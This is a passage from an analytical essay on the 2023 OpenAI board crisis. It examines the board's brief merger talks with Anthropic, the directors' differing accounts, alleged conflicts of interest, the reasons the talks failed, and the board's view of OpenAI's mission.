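While looking for a replacement, the board was also negotiating with Altman about his return. Field describes 78 texts that Altman and Murati exchanged over 14 hours, from early Sunday evening to Monday morning. Altman told her that D'Angelo was "trying to get the board to agree to a configuration", but that he and Microsoft's Satya Nadella had told D'Angelo it didn't work. Later he asked whether things looked "directionally good or bad", and she answered that they were "very bad". CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the exchange inspired many internet jokes when it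 came out at the trial.

Murati told Altman that the directors were convinced he had to go. He asked why they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". She replied that they wanted a new chief executive that night and that it would be "rando twitch guy", meaning Shear.

Field puts this part of the exchange at around 2:30 a.m. on Monday, which can't be Pacific time. Shear had accepted on Sunday, and The Information reported at 12:17 a.m. Pacific time on Monday that Altman was joining Microsoft. The timestamp is probably from another time zone. If it is in Universal Time, Murati told Altman about Shear at about 6:30 p.m. Pacific time on Sunday.

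This evidence makes the talks with Anthropic look less like a settled plan than Sutskever's testimony alone does. That weekend the directors were also considering Altman's return and looking for a caretaker, which fits Toner's phrase "our set of difficult options". By Sunday evening the board had chosen Shear.

### The texts about intellectual property

Texts from November 2023 indicate that some of OpenAI's leaders believed the board might move the company's intellectual property to Anthropic, according to *Musk Suit Reveals 2017 Plan to Fold OpenAI Into Tesla*, a Particle News digest of trial coverage. The digest does not quote the texts or say who wrote them.

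In the same sentence, it said that the board wanted to keep Altman away from work on AGI. That is easier to check, because Field quotes Murati telling Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and that they didn't want his "hand on agi". Field quotes many of their messages, but none of those mentions Anthropic or intellectual property, so it is hard to tell whether someone at OpenAI had learned of an actual plan, was repeating a rumour or was guessing.

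The fear would have had some basis, because the board was talking to Anthropic and a merger would have put OpenAI's models, code and research under the same management as Anthropic's. An executive who heard about the talks could reasonably have described that as handing over the company's intellectual property, especially if most of the staff were about to leave for Microsoft, leaving little else to merge.

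In the published pages of his deposition, Sutskever did not describe any proposal for the board to give or sell OpenAI's technology to Anthropic without a merger. The 2023 reports and the press accounts of Toner's testimony do not mention one either. Microsoft, as OpenAI's main investor, would have had strong reasons to fight such a transfer.

Neither Altman nor Murati was on the board by then, so even a clear text from one of them would mainly be evidence of what they believed. Murati would be the better witness, because she was meeting the directors that Sunday and they had refused to let Altman join. But her other messages do not suggest that Anthropic was her main worry. On Monday morning she asked Nadella for a public statement supporting OpenAI's team, so that it would not lose researchers "to Demis or Elon" (Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk).

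## Which directors favoured a merger, and did ties to Anthropic matter?

Sutskever is the only one of the four directors who has said that he opposed merging with Anthropic. Toner has testified that the idea was worth considering, but she denies that she or the other two supported it. McCauley and D'Angelo do not appear to have publicly stated a clear view. Their views mattered because three of the four votes would presumably have been enough to go ahead without Sutskever.

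Sarah Eddy, the OpenAI lawyer who asked Sutskever about the talks, also asked him about links between Toner and Anthropic. Her questions suggested that Toner had a conflict of interest. The links are real but indirect, and Toner's opinion of Anthropic would explain any interest she had in a merger at least as well as the links would.

### Sutskever

Sutskever told Eddy that he had been "very unhappy" about the merger proposal, but gave no reason beyond not wanting it. She asked him twice why and then moved on. The press reported no reason from his trial testimony either.

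Sutskever came closest to giving a reason against the merger when he talked about a different deal. In 2017 Musk wanted Tesla to take over OpenAI. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, quotes Sutskever as saying that this would "kill a dream". He said that people who start a company have dreams for it, and in general they give those up when another company absorbs it. The same objection would apply to a merger that put Anthropic's leaders in charge.

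He seems to have held this view for years. Robertson and colleagues describe a September 2017 email in which Shivon Zilis, who was promoting Musk's plan, complained that Brockman and Sutskever were "holding firm" on control. The two men did not want Musk or anyone else to control OpenAI.

Sutskever may also have had personal reasons. A merger would probably have put him under Dario Amodei, and he had thought Amodei's earlier terms for staying at OpenAI were unfair. Eddy had asked him about those terms minutes before she raised the merger, but she did not ask whether they had influenced him. He seems to have worried less about money. When Molo, Musk's lawyer, asked whether he had been concerned that Saturday about losing his OpenAI equity, he said he had not.

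### Toner

In a November 2025 post quoted by Marketing AI Institute, Toner said it was false that she had "made the board <> Anthropic call happen". She also disagreed with Sutskever's recollection "that board members other than him were supportive of a merge".

Toner's denial about the call does not quite contradict Sutskever, who did not know which side had made contact. But he believed she was the director in touch with Anthropic, and he remembered her telling the others about the proposal, which she did not dispute in the post.

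She directly contradicts him about support for a merger, and her statement covers McCauley, D'Angelo and herself. However, she did not write that the three had opposed a merger or refused to discuss one. An undecided director could truthfully say that she had not been supportive.

Toner's testimony fits that reading. In Field and Lopatto's account, she called a merger "an option worth considering" during a series of questions about how the board made decisions. The jury had just heard that the directors did not let Altman or Brockman give their side, did not look at their personnel files, and did not consult Microsoft or any other investor. Toner was therefore defending the decision to discuss a merger against questions about how carelessly the board had acted, not saying how she would have voted.

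The jury saw this testimony in May 2026, but lawyers had recorded it earlier, on a date the trial reports do not give. She may have testified before she wrote the post, so the testimony does not show that she retreated from it.

Sutskever disliked the idea of a merger as soon as he heard it. Toner thought it was worth considering, even during a weekend of crisis when the directors had very little time.

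### McCauley and D'Angelo

The reported parts of McCauley's testimony are about Altman, Murati and the effect of profit incentives. The Verge's reporters don't mention her saying anything about Anthropic.

One possible exception is in Vocolife, the AI-generated summary of an AOL.com article. The summary begins with "former OpenAI board members" describing an "extremely risky" near-merger with Anthropic. It names only two former directors, Toner and McCauley, and does not attribute the phrase to either, so the words could be either woman's or the journalist's.

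If McCauley did call the merger extremely risky, that would make Toner's denial more believable, since people do not usually talk that way about plans they are keen on. But McCauley could still have supported it, because the directors already faced the possible loss of the whole company and the alternatives may have looked worse.

D'Angelo's view is even harder to establish. He was deeply involved in removing Altman. Sutskever testified that it was probably D'Angelo who asked him to write the 52-page memo and who first asked whether he had screenshots. But no statement by him about the merger seems to have become public. D'Angelo stayed on OpenAI's board after the other three left, which gave him good reason not to discuss a plan to put a competitor in charge.

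D'Angelo worked on an arrangement for Altman's return that Sunday, which is weak evidence that he was not determined to merge with Anthropic. But Amodei may already have said no by then, so D'Angelo could still have wanted a merger the day before.

For both directors, then, the direct evidence consists of two general statements by colleagues, and those colleagues disagree.

### How far the accounts agree

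Much of the apparent conflict comes from the word "supportive", which can describe anyone from a director who pressed for a merger to one who merely raised no objection. The accounts look closer once these attitudes are separate:

| Attitude to the merger | Sutskever on the other three directors | Toner |
|---|---|---|
| Advocating it: urging the others to agree | Does not "remember definitively" whether anyone did | Denies that any of the three even supported it |
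| Supporting it: wanting it to happen | "A lot more supportive" | Denies this of all three |
| Willing to consider it | Implied | Says this of herself |
| Not objecting to it | "None were unsupportive" | Has not said |

The only clear disagreement between Sutskever and Toner is over whether the other directors wanted a merger. Given the wording of Sutskever's answers, both could be honest even about that.

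Eddy asked Sutskever whether the other directors were "supportive", and he replied that they were "a lot more supportive, yes", apparently meaning more than he was. When she asked whether all of them were, he said only that "at the very least, none were unsupportive". He could not say for certain whether anyone had advocated the merger. When she asked who had struck him as the most supportive, he named Toner, but that answer only compares her with the other directors and does not show that she was enthusiastic.

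Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea, so colleagues who simply listened with interest would have seemed a lot more supportive than he was. Toner could remember the same conversation as one in which nobody committed to anything.

This probably does not fully remove the disagreement. Sutskever did say "yes", and he seems to have come away believing that the others liked the idea more than he did. The board also held a call with Anthropic's leaders, so at least one director must have wanted to find out whether a merger could work. But no record of a vote has come out, and Sutskever did not describe one. The evidence better fits a board that was willing to explore a merger than one that had decided to merge.

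Another reason to be cautious about Sutskever's ranking of Toner as the most supportive director is that he already thought of her as an admirer of Anthropic. A few weeks before the talks, he had been annoyed with her for publicly praising the company, and at one point he had supported removing her from the board. His memory may be accurate, but he could easily have mistaken her questions about a merger for enthusiasm.

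### Eddy's questions about Toner's connections

A director has a conflict of interest when a personal interest or loyalty could affect her judgment on the organisation's behalf, even if she has done nothing wrong. Boards usually have directors declare their connections and, if these are serious, stay out of the decision. Someone can therefore think that Toner should have declared her links to Anthropic without thinking that they influenced her.

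Eddy never stated an argument of this kind. She put a series of facts to Sutskever and left the listener to connect them:

1. Toner had once been associated with Open Philanthropy, an organisation that makes grants for AI safety and other causes.
2. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy and a former OpenAI director, is married to Daniela Amodei.
3. Daniela and Dario Amodei are sister and brother, and both work at Anthropic.
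4. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI.

Eddy also asked about Toner's remark that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission. After spending some time on Sutskever's memo, she asked about Anthropic, the merger and who had supported it most. Eddy implied that Toner had been ready to hand OpenAI to people Toner was close to.

Sutskever was a weak witness on most of these points. He had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's association with Open Philanthropy, and he believed that Karnofsky was or had been connected with it. He firmly confirmed the marriage and the family relationship, which were not in doubt.

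The weakest part of the argument is that Toner's connection to Anthropic was indirect. It ran through Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder, Karnofsky, was married to Daniela Amodei. Eddy said only that Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy "at some point", and did not say what she had done there or when she had left. By November 2023 Toner worked at Georgetown. She may well have known Karnofsky and Amodei personally, and friendship can affect judgment as much as money, but Eddy did not ask about a friendship.

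Karnofsky's own role at Anthropic, if he had one at the time, would have been a closer link. Eddy asked in October 2025 whether he "is also associated with Anthropic". Sutskever was not certain, but believed he had been at some point. Neither gave a date, so the exchange does not establish that Karnofsky worked for Anthropic during the talks. As Daniela Amodei's husband, he had an obvious interest in the company's success, but that interest was not Toner's.

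Nothing in the published pages suggests that Toner owned part of Anthropic, took money from it or expected a job there. Any of these would have been a clear conflict of interest, and she would have had to stay out of the discussion.

The other directors also had connections to Anthropic's leaders. Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley had all served on OpenAI's board with Karnofsky, and they were directors while Dario Amodei was running much of the company's research. Sutskever and Amodei had set the research direction together. The field was so small that excluding every director with such a connection would have left the board with no members.

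Sutskever had a more direct interest in the merger than Toner did. He worked at OpenAI, owned equity in it and had a history of disagreement with the man who might have become his boss. If Toner's former association is a reason to doubt her judgment of the merger, there is more reason to doubt Sutskever's.

It is not known whether the directors discussed any of this before they spoke to Anthropic, and they may not have thought of it. Sutskever thought the board was inexperienced, and Lopatto reports that Microsoft's Nadella told the court it had seemed "sort of amateur city" to him. Both men were talking about the firing, but a more experienced board would probably have asked each director about connections to Anthropic before the call and recorded the answers, which would have protected Toner as well as OpenAI.

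### The October 2023 paper

The article Eddy mentioned was *Decoding Intentions*, a paper Toner co-wrote for the Georgetown centre where she worked. Axios (2023) noted reports that it had been one source of tension between Altman and the board. The paper is better evidence of Toner's attitude than the links to Karnofsky, because it contains her own views and came out only weeks before the talks.

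Most of it has nothing to do with OpenAI or Anthropic. Toner and her co-authors wanted to know how governments and companies can convince others that they mean what they say about AI. Their answer was "costly signals", statements or actions that will cost the sender something if it does not keep its word. The cost might be money, votes or reputation. They described four kinds:

- **Tying hands:** making a public commitment that would be embarrassing or politically expensive to break.
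- **Sunk costs:** paying at the start, for example by investing heavily in testing facilities.
- **Installment costs:** taking on a cost that continues into the future, such as regular inspections.
- **Reducible costs:** paying at the start for something that may later earn the money back, such as AI models that are easier to interpret.

They applied this to military AI, to governments' promises to build democratic values into AI, and to companies' releases of large language models. They discussed OpenAI and Anthropic under the last of these.

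The example from OpenAI was the "system card" for GPT-4, a document about the model's risks that the company published alongside it. The example from Anthropic was its decision to hold back Claude until another company had released something similar. Toner and her co-authors classed this as an installment cost, since Anthropic had given up revenue it would not get back. They thought the delay made Anthropic's promises more credible because a company that did not care about safety would have had no reason to wait. They wrote that Anthropic had shown it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have caused elsewhere. OpenAI's system card came across as a less successful signal than Anthropic's delay.

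Sutskever correctly remembered that the paper praised Anthropic, and Eddy correctly called it critical of OpenAI. But these comments were a small part of the paper, which was written for policymakers. Toner was using the two companies as examples, not telling OpenAI to copy Anthropic.

Even so, the paper was generous to Anthropic. It said the company's motive for the delay was to promote better industry norms, not to win back the lost revenue through a larger market share. If Reuters is right that Altman rushed ChatGPT out because of Claude, the delay may have done little to prevent a race. An OpenAI director who put her name to such a comparison with a competitor could expect her colleagues to object.

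Ties to Anthropic did matter. Futurism, citing an email seen by The New York Times, reported that Altman reprimanded Toner over her paper. He said it put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over a leak of users' data, and that any criticism from a director "carries a lot of weight". Sutskever testified that he found publishing the paper a "strange" thing for her to do, and "not far from obviously inappropriate". He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board.

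The dispute then turned against Altman. According to Field and Lopatto, he told Sutskever that another director had suggested Toner should resign, but that director said she never had. They do not name her, but McCauley was the only other woman on the board. To the directors who were already worried about Altman's honesty, his claim looked like a lie about one of them.

Altman had been trying to remove Toner from the board, which gave her a much more immediate personal interest than an old association with Open Philanthropy. This is a reason to look carefully at her part in firing him, but it does not explain why she would want Anthropic's leaders to replace him, since any other chief executive would also have ended the threat to her seat.

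### Did the connections influence her?

The paper shows that Toner thought well of Anthropic's conduct, but an opinion about a company is not a conflict of interest. Directors are supposed to have views on who would run their organisation well. If Toner believed that Anthropic was more careful than OpenAI about releasing its models, she had a reason to consider its leaders whether or not she knew any of them.

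She also had her own reasons to be dissatisfied with OpenAI. Robertson and colleagues report her testimony that OpenAI's internal safety board became only "somewhat less slapdash" over time. She also said the launch of ChatGPT had led her to believe Altman was not motivated to help the directors oversee the company.

Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's team responsible for keeping highly capable AI under human control, also came to prefer Anthropic. He resigned in May 2024, saying that management had not given the team the resources it had promised. He then joined Anthropic, which Fortune (2024) described as the rival that Toner had praised. His case shows that someone who worked on safety at OpenAI could reach an opinion similar to Toner's through his work there, but it is not evidence about her motives.

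The order of events makes a stronger version of the accusation unlikely, namely that Toner helped to fire Altman so that Anthropic could take over. She testified that the firing began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns about Altman, and Sutskever was the director who most disliked the merger. After she left the board, Toner also wrote that the directors had not been "motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work", as Robison (2023) reported. That is her own defence of the firing, and it does not cover what the directors considered once Altman had gone.

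Toner's defenders can also point out that the board approached three people besides Amodei about the job, by Palazzolo's count in *Anthropic Goes It Alone*, and that none of them has a reported connection of this kind to Toner. This helps her case less if Amodei was the board's first choice, because the other approaches would then show that the directors badly needed a chief executive, but not why they tried him first. His record at OpenAI and Anthropic is enough to explain that.

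Eddy's line of questioning also depends heavily on Sutskever's memory of the other directors. If he is right that McCauley and D'Angelo were supportive too, two people for whom Eddy suggested no special link to Anthropic had reached much the same view as Toner, so her connections are not needed to explain it. At most, they might explain why she seemed somewhat keener than the other two, but her published opinion of Anthropic already explains that. If Sutskever is wrong about McCauley and D'Angelo, his impression of Toner becomes less reliable as well.

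Messages between Toner and Anthropic's leaders from before the call would be much better evidence, as would any sign that she stood to gain from a merger. Neither appears to have become public.

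## Why did the talks fail?

The best-supported explanation is that Dario Amodei would not leave Anthropic to run OpenAI, and Anthropic's leaders saw practical problems with merging the two companies instead. Sutskever is the only participant whose account of how the talks ended has become public, and he did not know what those problems were. Neither the Amodeis nor Anthropic appears to have commented publicly on the talks.

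### Amodei's refusal and Anthropic's excitement

The Information reported on 20 November 2023 that Amodei had "quickly turned down" the job because of his position at Anthropic, but it did not report that he had refused the merger. Dastin and Dugar wrote that he declined both, but gave no reasons.

Sutskever's description of the Anthropic call sounds friendlier. He recalled Anthropic "expressing their excitement" about the merger, but said it also raised "some practical obstacles" and "so the proposal did not continue". The discussions lasted "extremely briefly".

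Amodei could have turned down the job at once while he and his colleagues were still excited about a merger, which would have let him run OpenAI without leaving Anthropic. His position at Anthropic therefore explains why he would not take the job without a merger, but something else must have stopped the merger itself.

Anthropic's founders had reason to be excited. They had quarrelled with Altman and Brockman, who had just lost their seats on the board, and they now had a chance to take over the company they had left three years earlier. But Sutskever did not say who had expressed the excitement. At least three people from Anthropic were on the call, and one of the others may have been keener than Dario Amodei. They may also have been polite, since people often praise an offer before turning it down.

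The accounts differ slightly on who ended the talks. Dastin and Dugar's sources said Amodei declined. Sutskever described a proposal that lapsed after Anthropic raised problems, and did not describe anyone refusing. *Anthropic vs OpenAI long running feud shaping the future of AI*, a Reuters article in Daily Sabah from June 2026, reports that the board considered the merger briefly and then "moved on to other ideas". The article attributes this to a deposition by a former OpenAI executive, evidently Sutskever, but the published pages of his deposition do not include the part about other ideas.

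These accounts may all describe the same ending, in which Anthropic listed difficulties that the board could not solve that weekend. The board probably did not drop the idea by choice, since according to The Decoder it turned to other candidates only after Amodei had said no.

### Who would have owned the merged company?

Any merger would have had to settle how much of the combined company each side received. In a share-for-share merger, the owners of both companies exchange their holdings for shares in the new one, in proportion to what each company is worth. At the valuations The Decoder reported ($80 billion to $90 billion for OpenAI and $20 billion to $30 billion for Anthropic), Anthropic's share would have been its own value divided by the two values added together:

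- At the lowest, 20 ÷ (20 + 90), or about 18%
- At the highest, 30 ÷ (30 + 80), or about 27%

OpenAI's investors and staff would have owned roughly three-quarters of the merged company or more, while Anthropic's leaders ran it. In an ordinary company, owners with that much stock could elect new directors and replace the management. OpenAI's investors elected no directors, so the nonprofit's board could have put Anthropic's leaders in charge regardless of how the shares were divided. But some of the owners had other ways to resist, since employees could leave and Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computers.

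The sum also relies on two valuations that were almost certainly out of date. The figure for OpenAI came from a planned sale of employees' shares, which Altman's dismissal had put in doubt. The Decoder expected much of the company's value to disappear if he did not return. The figure for Anthropic was what it hoped investors would pay, and its prospects improved quickly that weekend as more than 100 OpenAI customers reportedly contacted it.

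The split would have changed quickly as OpenAI lost value, even if Anthropic's value had stayed the same:

| OpenAI's value | Anthropic's share, lowest | Anthropic's share, highest |
|---|---|---|
| $80–90 billion, as reported | 18% | 27% |
| $40–45 billion, after losing half | 31% | 43% |
| $20–22.5 billion, after losing three-quarters | 47% | 60% |

Nobody could have known that weekend which row was closest to the truth. OpenAI's owners would have argued for the top row and Anthropic's for the bottom one. Companies in that position would normally wait for things to settle, but the board did not have time.

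OpenAI's cap on profits makes the calculation even harder, because a dollar's worth of OpenAI was not equivalent to a dollar's worth of Anthropic. Suppose one person had invested $1 million in each company, and both investments grew 200-fold. The Anthropic stake would be worth $200 million. The OpenAI stake, if bought in the first round, would be capped at 100 times the investment, or $100 million, and the other $100 million would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI had said it expected to set lower caps for later investors.

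A merged company would have struggled to treat both companies' investors fairly. Lifting the cap on OpenAI investors' returns would have moved money to them from the nonprofit, and imposing a cap on Anthropic's investors would have taken away part of what they had paid for. OpenAI's valuation of $80 billion to $90 billion also probably left out the value of the nonprofit's right to everything above the cap. That right is very hard to price because it would be worth nothing unless OpenAI became enormously profitable, in which case it might be worth more than all the other stakes combined.

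There is no sign that anyone did these calculations at the time, or considered the other specific obstacles that outsiders have suggested. The contracts and pressures behind those obstacles existed, but outsiders have only inferred that they stopped the merger.

### Microsoft's money, licence and computers

Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and could veto some of its major decisions. It had also been OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider since 2019, so OpenAI trained and ran its models on Microsoft's computers. Anthropic had chosen Amazon as its main cloud provider only two months before the talks, and had agreed to use Amazon's AI chips. A merged company would have had to renegotiate at least one of these deals or divide its work between two competing suppliers.

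Microsoft also had a licence to use OpenAI's technology. Altman seems to have thought it would let him start again without OpenAI. Late on Sunday night he discussed with Murati how to get the company back. If that failed, he wrote, "we have a new thing and the compute and the ip", according to Internal Tech Emails' *Directionally very bad*, a collection of texts from the Musk lawsuit. The "new thing" was presumably the subsidiary Microsoft was preparing for him and his colleagues.

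If Altman was right, Microsoft could have kept using OpenAI's technology after a merger, with the help of many of the people who had built it. That would have made OpenAI much less valuable to Anthropic. But Altman was trying to rally a colleague, and he did not explain in his text what the licence allowed.

Altman also raised the idea that evening of Microsoft buying OpenAI, and asked Murati whether this would "provide the governance the board wants". The directors do not seem to have pursued it. Still, it suggests that Anthropic was not the only possible partner, and Microsoft already had the contracts and the computers.

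A less likely explanation is that Microsoft stopped the talks. None of the accounts describes it objecting to the merger, or even knowing about it before the press did. Murati asked Nadella to join a meeting with the board at 7:40 p.m. on Sunday, around the time she told Altman that the directors had picked Shear. If Microsoft mattered, it was probably because Anthropic's leaders expected it to object.

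### Anthropic's investors and governance

Sutskever said that Anthropic raised the obstacles, so they may well have been on Anthropic's side. Marketing AI Institute guessed that the obstacles were "likely related to the complex investor agreements both companies held", but offered no evidence.

This guess is more plausible for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Apart from Microsoft, OpenAI's investors had little formal power to block a merger. They had agreed that the Charter came before their returns, although some considered suing the board over Altman's dismissal. Anthropic was a more conventional company. Most mergers of such companies need a shareholder vote as well as the directors' approval, so the Amodeis could not have committed Anthropic on a call.

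A merger would also have put Anthropic's funding at risk. Google had agreed to invest up to $2 billion. Amazon had invested only $1.25 billion of its promised $4 billion, and had until early 2024 to decide on the rest. Amazon wanted a major AI developer to use its cloud and its chips, so it would have had much less reason to pay the remaining $2.75 billion to a merged company that depended on Microsoft. Anthropic needed that money to train its models.

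These investments did not rule out a merger. Amazon and Google might have welcomed a stake in a company that owned ChatGPT, especially if it gave them a way into Microsoft's most important partnership. But Anthropic would have had to ask them, and there is no evidence that it did.

Anthropic's governance would have been another difficulty. Putting the merged company under OpenAI's nonprofit would have left the new Long-Term Benefit Trust with little to do. It would also have made Anthropic's leaders answerable to directors who had just dismissed a chief executive without warning. Anthropic's leaders could have asked for control of the nonprofit's board as well, but that would have required further negotiation.

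### The threatened resignations

News of the merger proposal infuriated many OpenAI employees, according to three people cited in a June 2026 Reuters article carried by Daily Sabah. The article adds that the anger continued after Altman's return. This anger probably did not end the talks, because Sutskever dated the proposal to the weekend and the press first reported the talks on Monday.

Some employees did suspect something earlier. On Sunday evening Altman asked Murati whether the directors wanted "the IP going to anthropic", and added, "that's what team thinks". Murati did not confirm or deny it, and replied only that the directors did not want his "hand on agi". Altman's text appears to be the basis for later reports that OpenAI's leaders feared losing the company's intellectual property to Anthropic.

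Threats to resign over Altman's dismissal are a more plausible reason the talks failed, because the threats began earlier. The first researchers left on Friday, and according to Vocolife, the executive team was threatening to leave at the time of the late-night call about a merger.

The staff letter came too late to affect the Anthropic call. Internal Tech Emails shows Altman asking on Sunday evening whether the team should send the board a letter. Murati told him that it wouldn't matter. Around midnight, Altman suggested a petition in which everyone would say they were going to quit and join him. Early on Monday morning, Murati told Scott that it had nearly 500 signatures. Anthropic's leaders could not have known that almost all of OpenAI's staff would sign, but they must have realised that many people might leave.

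That would have removed much of the reason for a merger. Anthropic already knew how to build large language models. OpenAI had far more users, a bigger research team and more computing power, but the researchers were preparing to leave and Microsoft owned the computers. Murati later testified that she had been "concerned about the company completely blowing up" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Putting a competitor's leaders in charge would have done little to calm employees who wanted Altman back.

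Microsoft made it easier for OpenAI employees to leave. Early on Monday, Murati asked Nadella to confirm that the new subsidiary would have jobs for all of them at the same pay, and he did so later that morning. Anthropic, with at most a few hundred employees, would have found it hard to match that offer or to replace the people who accepted it.

Anthropic could also expect to benefit from OpenAI's troubles without merging. The Information described the two companies as being in "fierce competition" for researchers and customers. OpenAI's customers were already contacting Anthropic, which could win some of their business and hire a few of the departing researchers without taking on OpenAI's debts to its investors or a hostile workforce. No source says that Anthropic's leaders reasoned this way, but it would have been a good reason to decline the merger.

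### Too little time

The directors needed a chief executive within a day or two, and a merger takes months. Competition law alone would have ruled out completing one that fast. Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice, and then usually wait at least 30 days. They must keep operating as separate businesses until the wait is over, so Anthropic's leaders could not have taken over OpenAI within days of agreeing to merge.

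Amodei could have got round this by becoming OpenAI's chief executive immediately and merging the companies later, but he would probably have had to give up his post at Anthropic first, with no guarantee that the merger would ever happen. The Clayton Act, a US competition law, generally bars the same person from being an officer or director of two competing corporations. If he refused the job because of his position at Anthropic, he would presumably have refused this arrangement too. There is no evidence that anyone discussed this problem, but it would explain how he could be interested in running both companies and still quickly turn down the OpenAI job, the only one of the two roles he could have started that week.

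Regulators might also have tried to block the merger. They worry most about mergers between close competitors, and The Decoder thought Anthropic's chatbot was the closest to OpenAI's in quality. In January 2024 the FTC ordered both companies, along with Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet, to hand over information about their partnerships. It would surely have examined a merger too. But Google and others were also building chatbots, and the companies could have argued that OpenAI would collapse without a deal.

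Anthropic also had reason to doubt that OpenAI's board would stay long enough to complete a merger. Altman texted Murati on Sunday that the directors "were the ones that asked as of yesterday morning" about his coming back. That would mean they approached him on Saturday, the day Sutskever first gave for the merger proposal. Also on Saturday, The Verge reported that the board had agreed in principle to resign. Amodei and his colleagues could have spent days negotiating with four directors who then resigned and were replaced after Altman's return.

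OpenAI's directors needed an answer almost at once, but could offer very little certainty about their company's staff, its value or even their own jobs. The shortage of time might not have ended the talks by itself, because the two sides could have signed a short statement of intent and left the details for later if they had badly wanted to merge.

### How well the evidence supports each explanation

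From strongest to weakest, the explanations rank as follows:

1. Amodei did not want to give up his position at Anthropic. The Information had this from a person with direct knowledge within days, and no later account contradicts it. It explains why he refused the job, but not why the merger failed.
2. Anthropic raised practical obstacles to the merger. Sutskever said so under oath, and he was on the call. His account fits Dastin and Dugar's report that Amodei turned the merger down, but he is the only named source for the obstacles and could not identify them.
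3. There was too little time, and OpenAI's staff were threatening to leave. Texts and other evidence from that weekend confirm both problems, and anyone on the call would probably have been aware of them. They are the most likely candidates for the obstacles Sutskever could not name.
4. Microsoft, Amazon and Google had conflicting interests. Their investments and cloud contracts would have made a merger very difficult, but only outside commentators have connected them with the end of the talks.
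5. The two sides could not have agreed on how to divide the shares or fit their governance together, or regulators would have blocked the merger. These problems would mostly have come up once the companies were negotiating terms. Palazzolo wrote in her newsletter for The Information that the idea "didn't get very far", and nothing published since suggests that they reached that stage.

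## What do the talks show about the directors' view of OpenAI's mission?

Toner believed that OpenAI's mission did not depend on the company's survival, and Sutskever agreed that this could be true in extreme circumstances. A director with that view could consider merging with a rival without betraying the mission. But no director has publicly given the mission as the reason for the talks with Anthropic, which took place when the board urgently needed a chief executive.

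### Toner's remark about destroying the company

In his deposition, Sutskever described a meeting between the board and OpenAI's executives after Altman's removal. The executives said that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner saying "something to the effect of that it is consistent", and thought she had put it even more directly.

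The remark became famous through the letter that OpenAI's employees sent the board on Monday 20 November. They wrote that the directors had told the leadership team that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". They blamed the whole board for the remark and did not name Toner. In other parts of the letter, quoted by the law professors Fan and Nguyen (2025) in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, the employees accused the directors of having "undermined our mission and company" and of lacking "care for our mission and employees". The signatories saw harming the company and harming the mission as much the same thing.

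Toner gave her account in a December 2023 Wall Street Journal interview, available from Kanebridge News as *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*. She said a lawyer for OpenAI had claimed that the directors were legally required to resign immediately, because if the company fell apart they would be in breach of their fiduciary duties, the legal duties of people who look after something on behalf of others. Toner, who took this as an "intimidation tactic", replied that the company's collapse "would actually be consistent with the mission". She says she meant that the mission did not by definition require OpenAI to exist. She added that the directors had "all worked very hard to ensure the company could continue succeeding".

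Sutskever remembered Toner answering the executives, while Toner remembered answering a lawyer. Both could be right if the lawyer was at the meeting. The remark sounds indifferent if she was answering executives who feared for their company, but as an answer to a lawyer it is a legal point, that the company's collapse would not prove the directors had failed in their duty. By December, Toner had an obvious reason to prefer the milder version. Still, the directors spent that weekend looking for someone to run OpenAI, which they would hardly have done if they had been content to lose it.

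Eddy, OpenAI's lawyer, asked Sutskever whether he had thought OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with the mission. He said he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which it would be, but "at that point in time, the answer was definitely 'No' for me". He did not describe those circumstances, but one might be that a company was about to release a dangerous system and its leaders refused to stop.

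Sutskever signed the employees' letter that Monday, which fits his answer. At the trial he called signing it a "Hail Mary" to stop the company from being destroyed, according to Mint's *Ilya Sutskever makes bombshell revelation on OpenAI-Anthropic merger*. He also told the court that OpenAI's mission "is larger than its nonprofit or for-profit structure". Toner and Sutskever therefore disagreed less about the mission than her remark suggests. Both distinguished the mission from the company, but Sutskever thought the mission needed the company in November 2023.

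Toner's remark is only indirect evidence about the merger. She made it in an argument over whether Altman should return, and no account of that argument mentions Anthropic. A merger also would not have destroyed OpenAI in the way the executives feared, because its models and products could have continued under new leaders, so a director could have rejected Toner's remark and still supported a merger.

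### The case for giving up independence

The argument that a merger could have been a proper choice has three premises:

1. The board's duty is to the mission.
2. The mission does not require OpenAI to survive as an independent company.
3. Another organisation might serve the mission better than OpenAI could on its own.

If all three premises are true, the directors could give up OpenAI's independence without failing in their duty. No director seems to have made this full argument in public, although Toner's explanation of her remark covers the first two.

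OpenAI's own documents strongly support the view that the directors' duty was to the mission rather than to investors. Its articles of incorporation, which set the nonprofit's legal purpose, commit it to the mission and rule out "the private gain of any person". In its Charter, OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Altman told Congress in May 2023, six months before the board dismissed him, that each director had to act "in furtherance of its mission" and that the nonprofit's principal beneficiary was "humanity, not OpenAI investors". Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter by legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, quotes these statements. The letter was part of a campaign against a restructuring of OpenAI, but the quoted words are those of OpenAI and its chief executive.

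David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury in Musk v. Altman that a nonprofit's directors must serve it with care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). A nonprofit has no owners, so its directors have no duty to make anyone a profit. Schizer said that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is a particularly important part of their job, and that they may dismiss one who is not advancing the mission.

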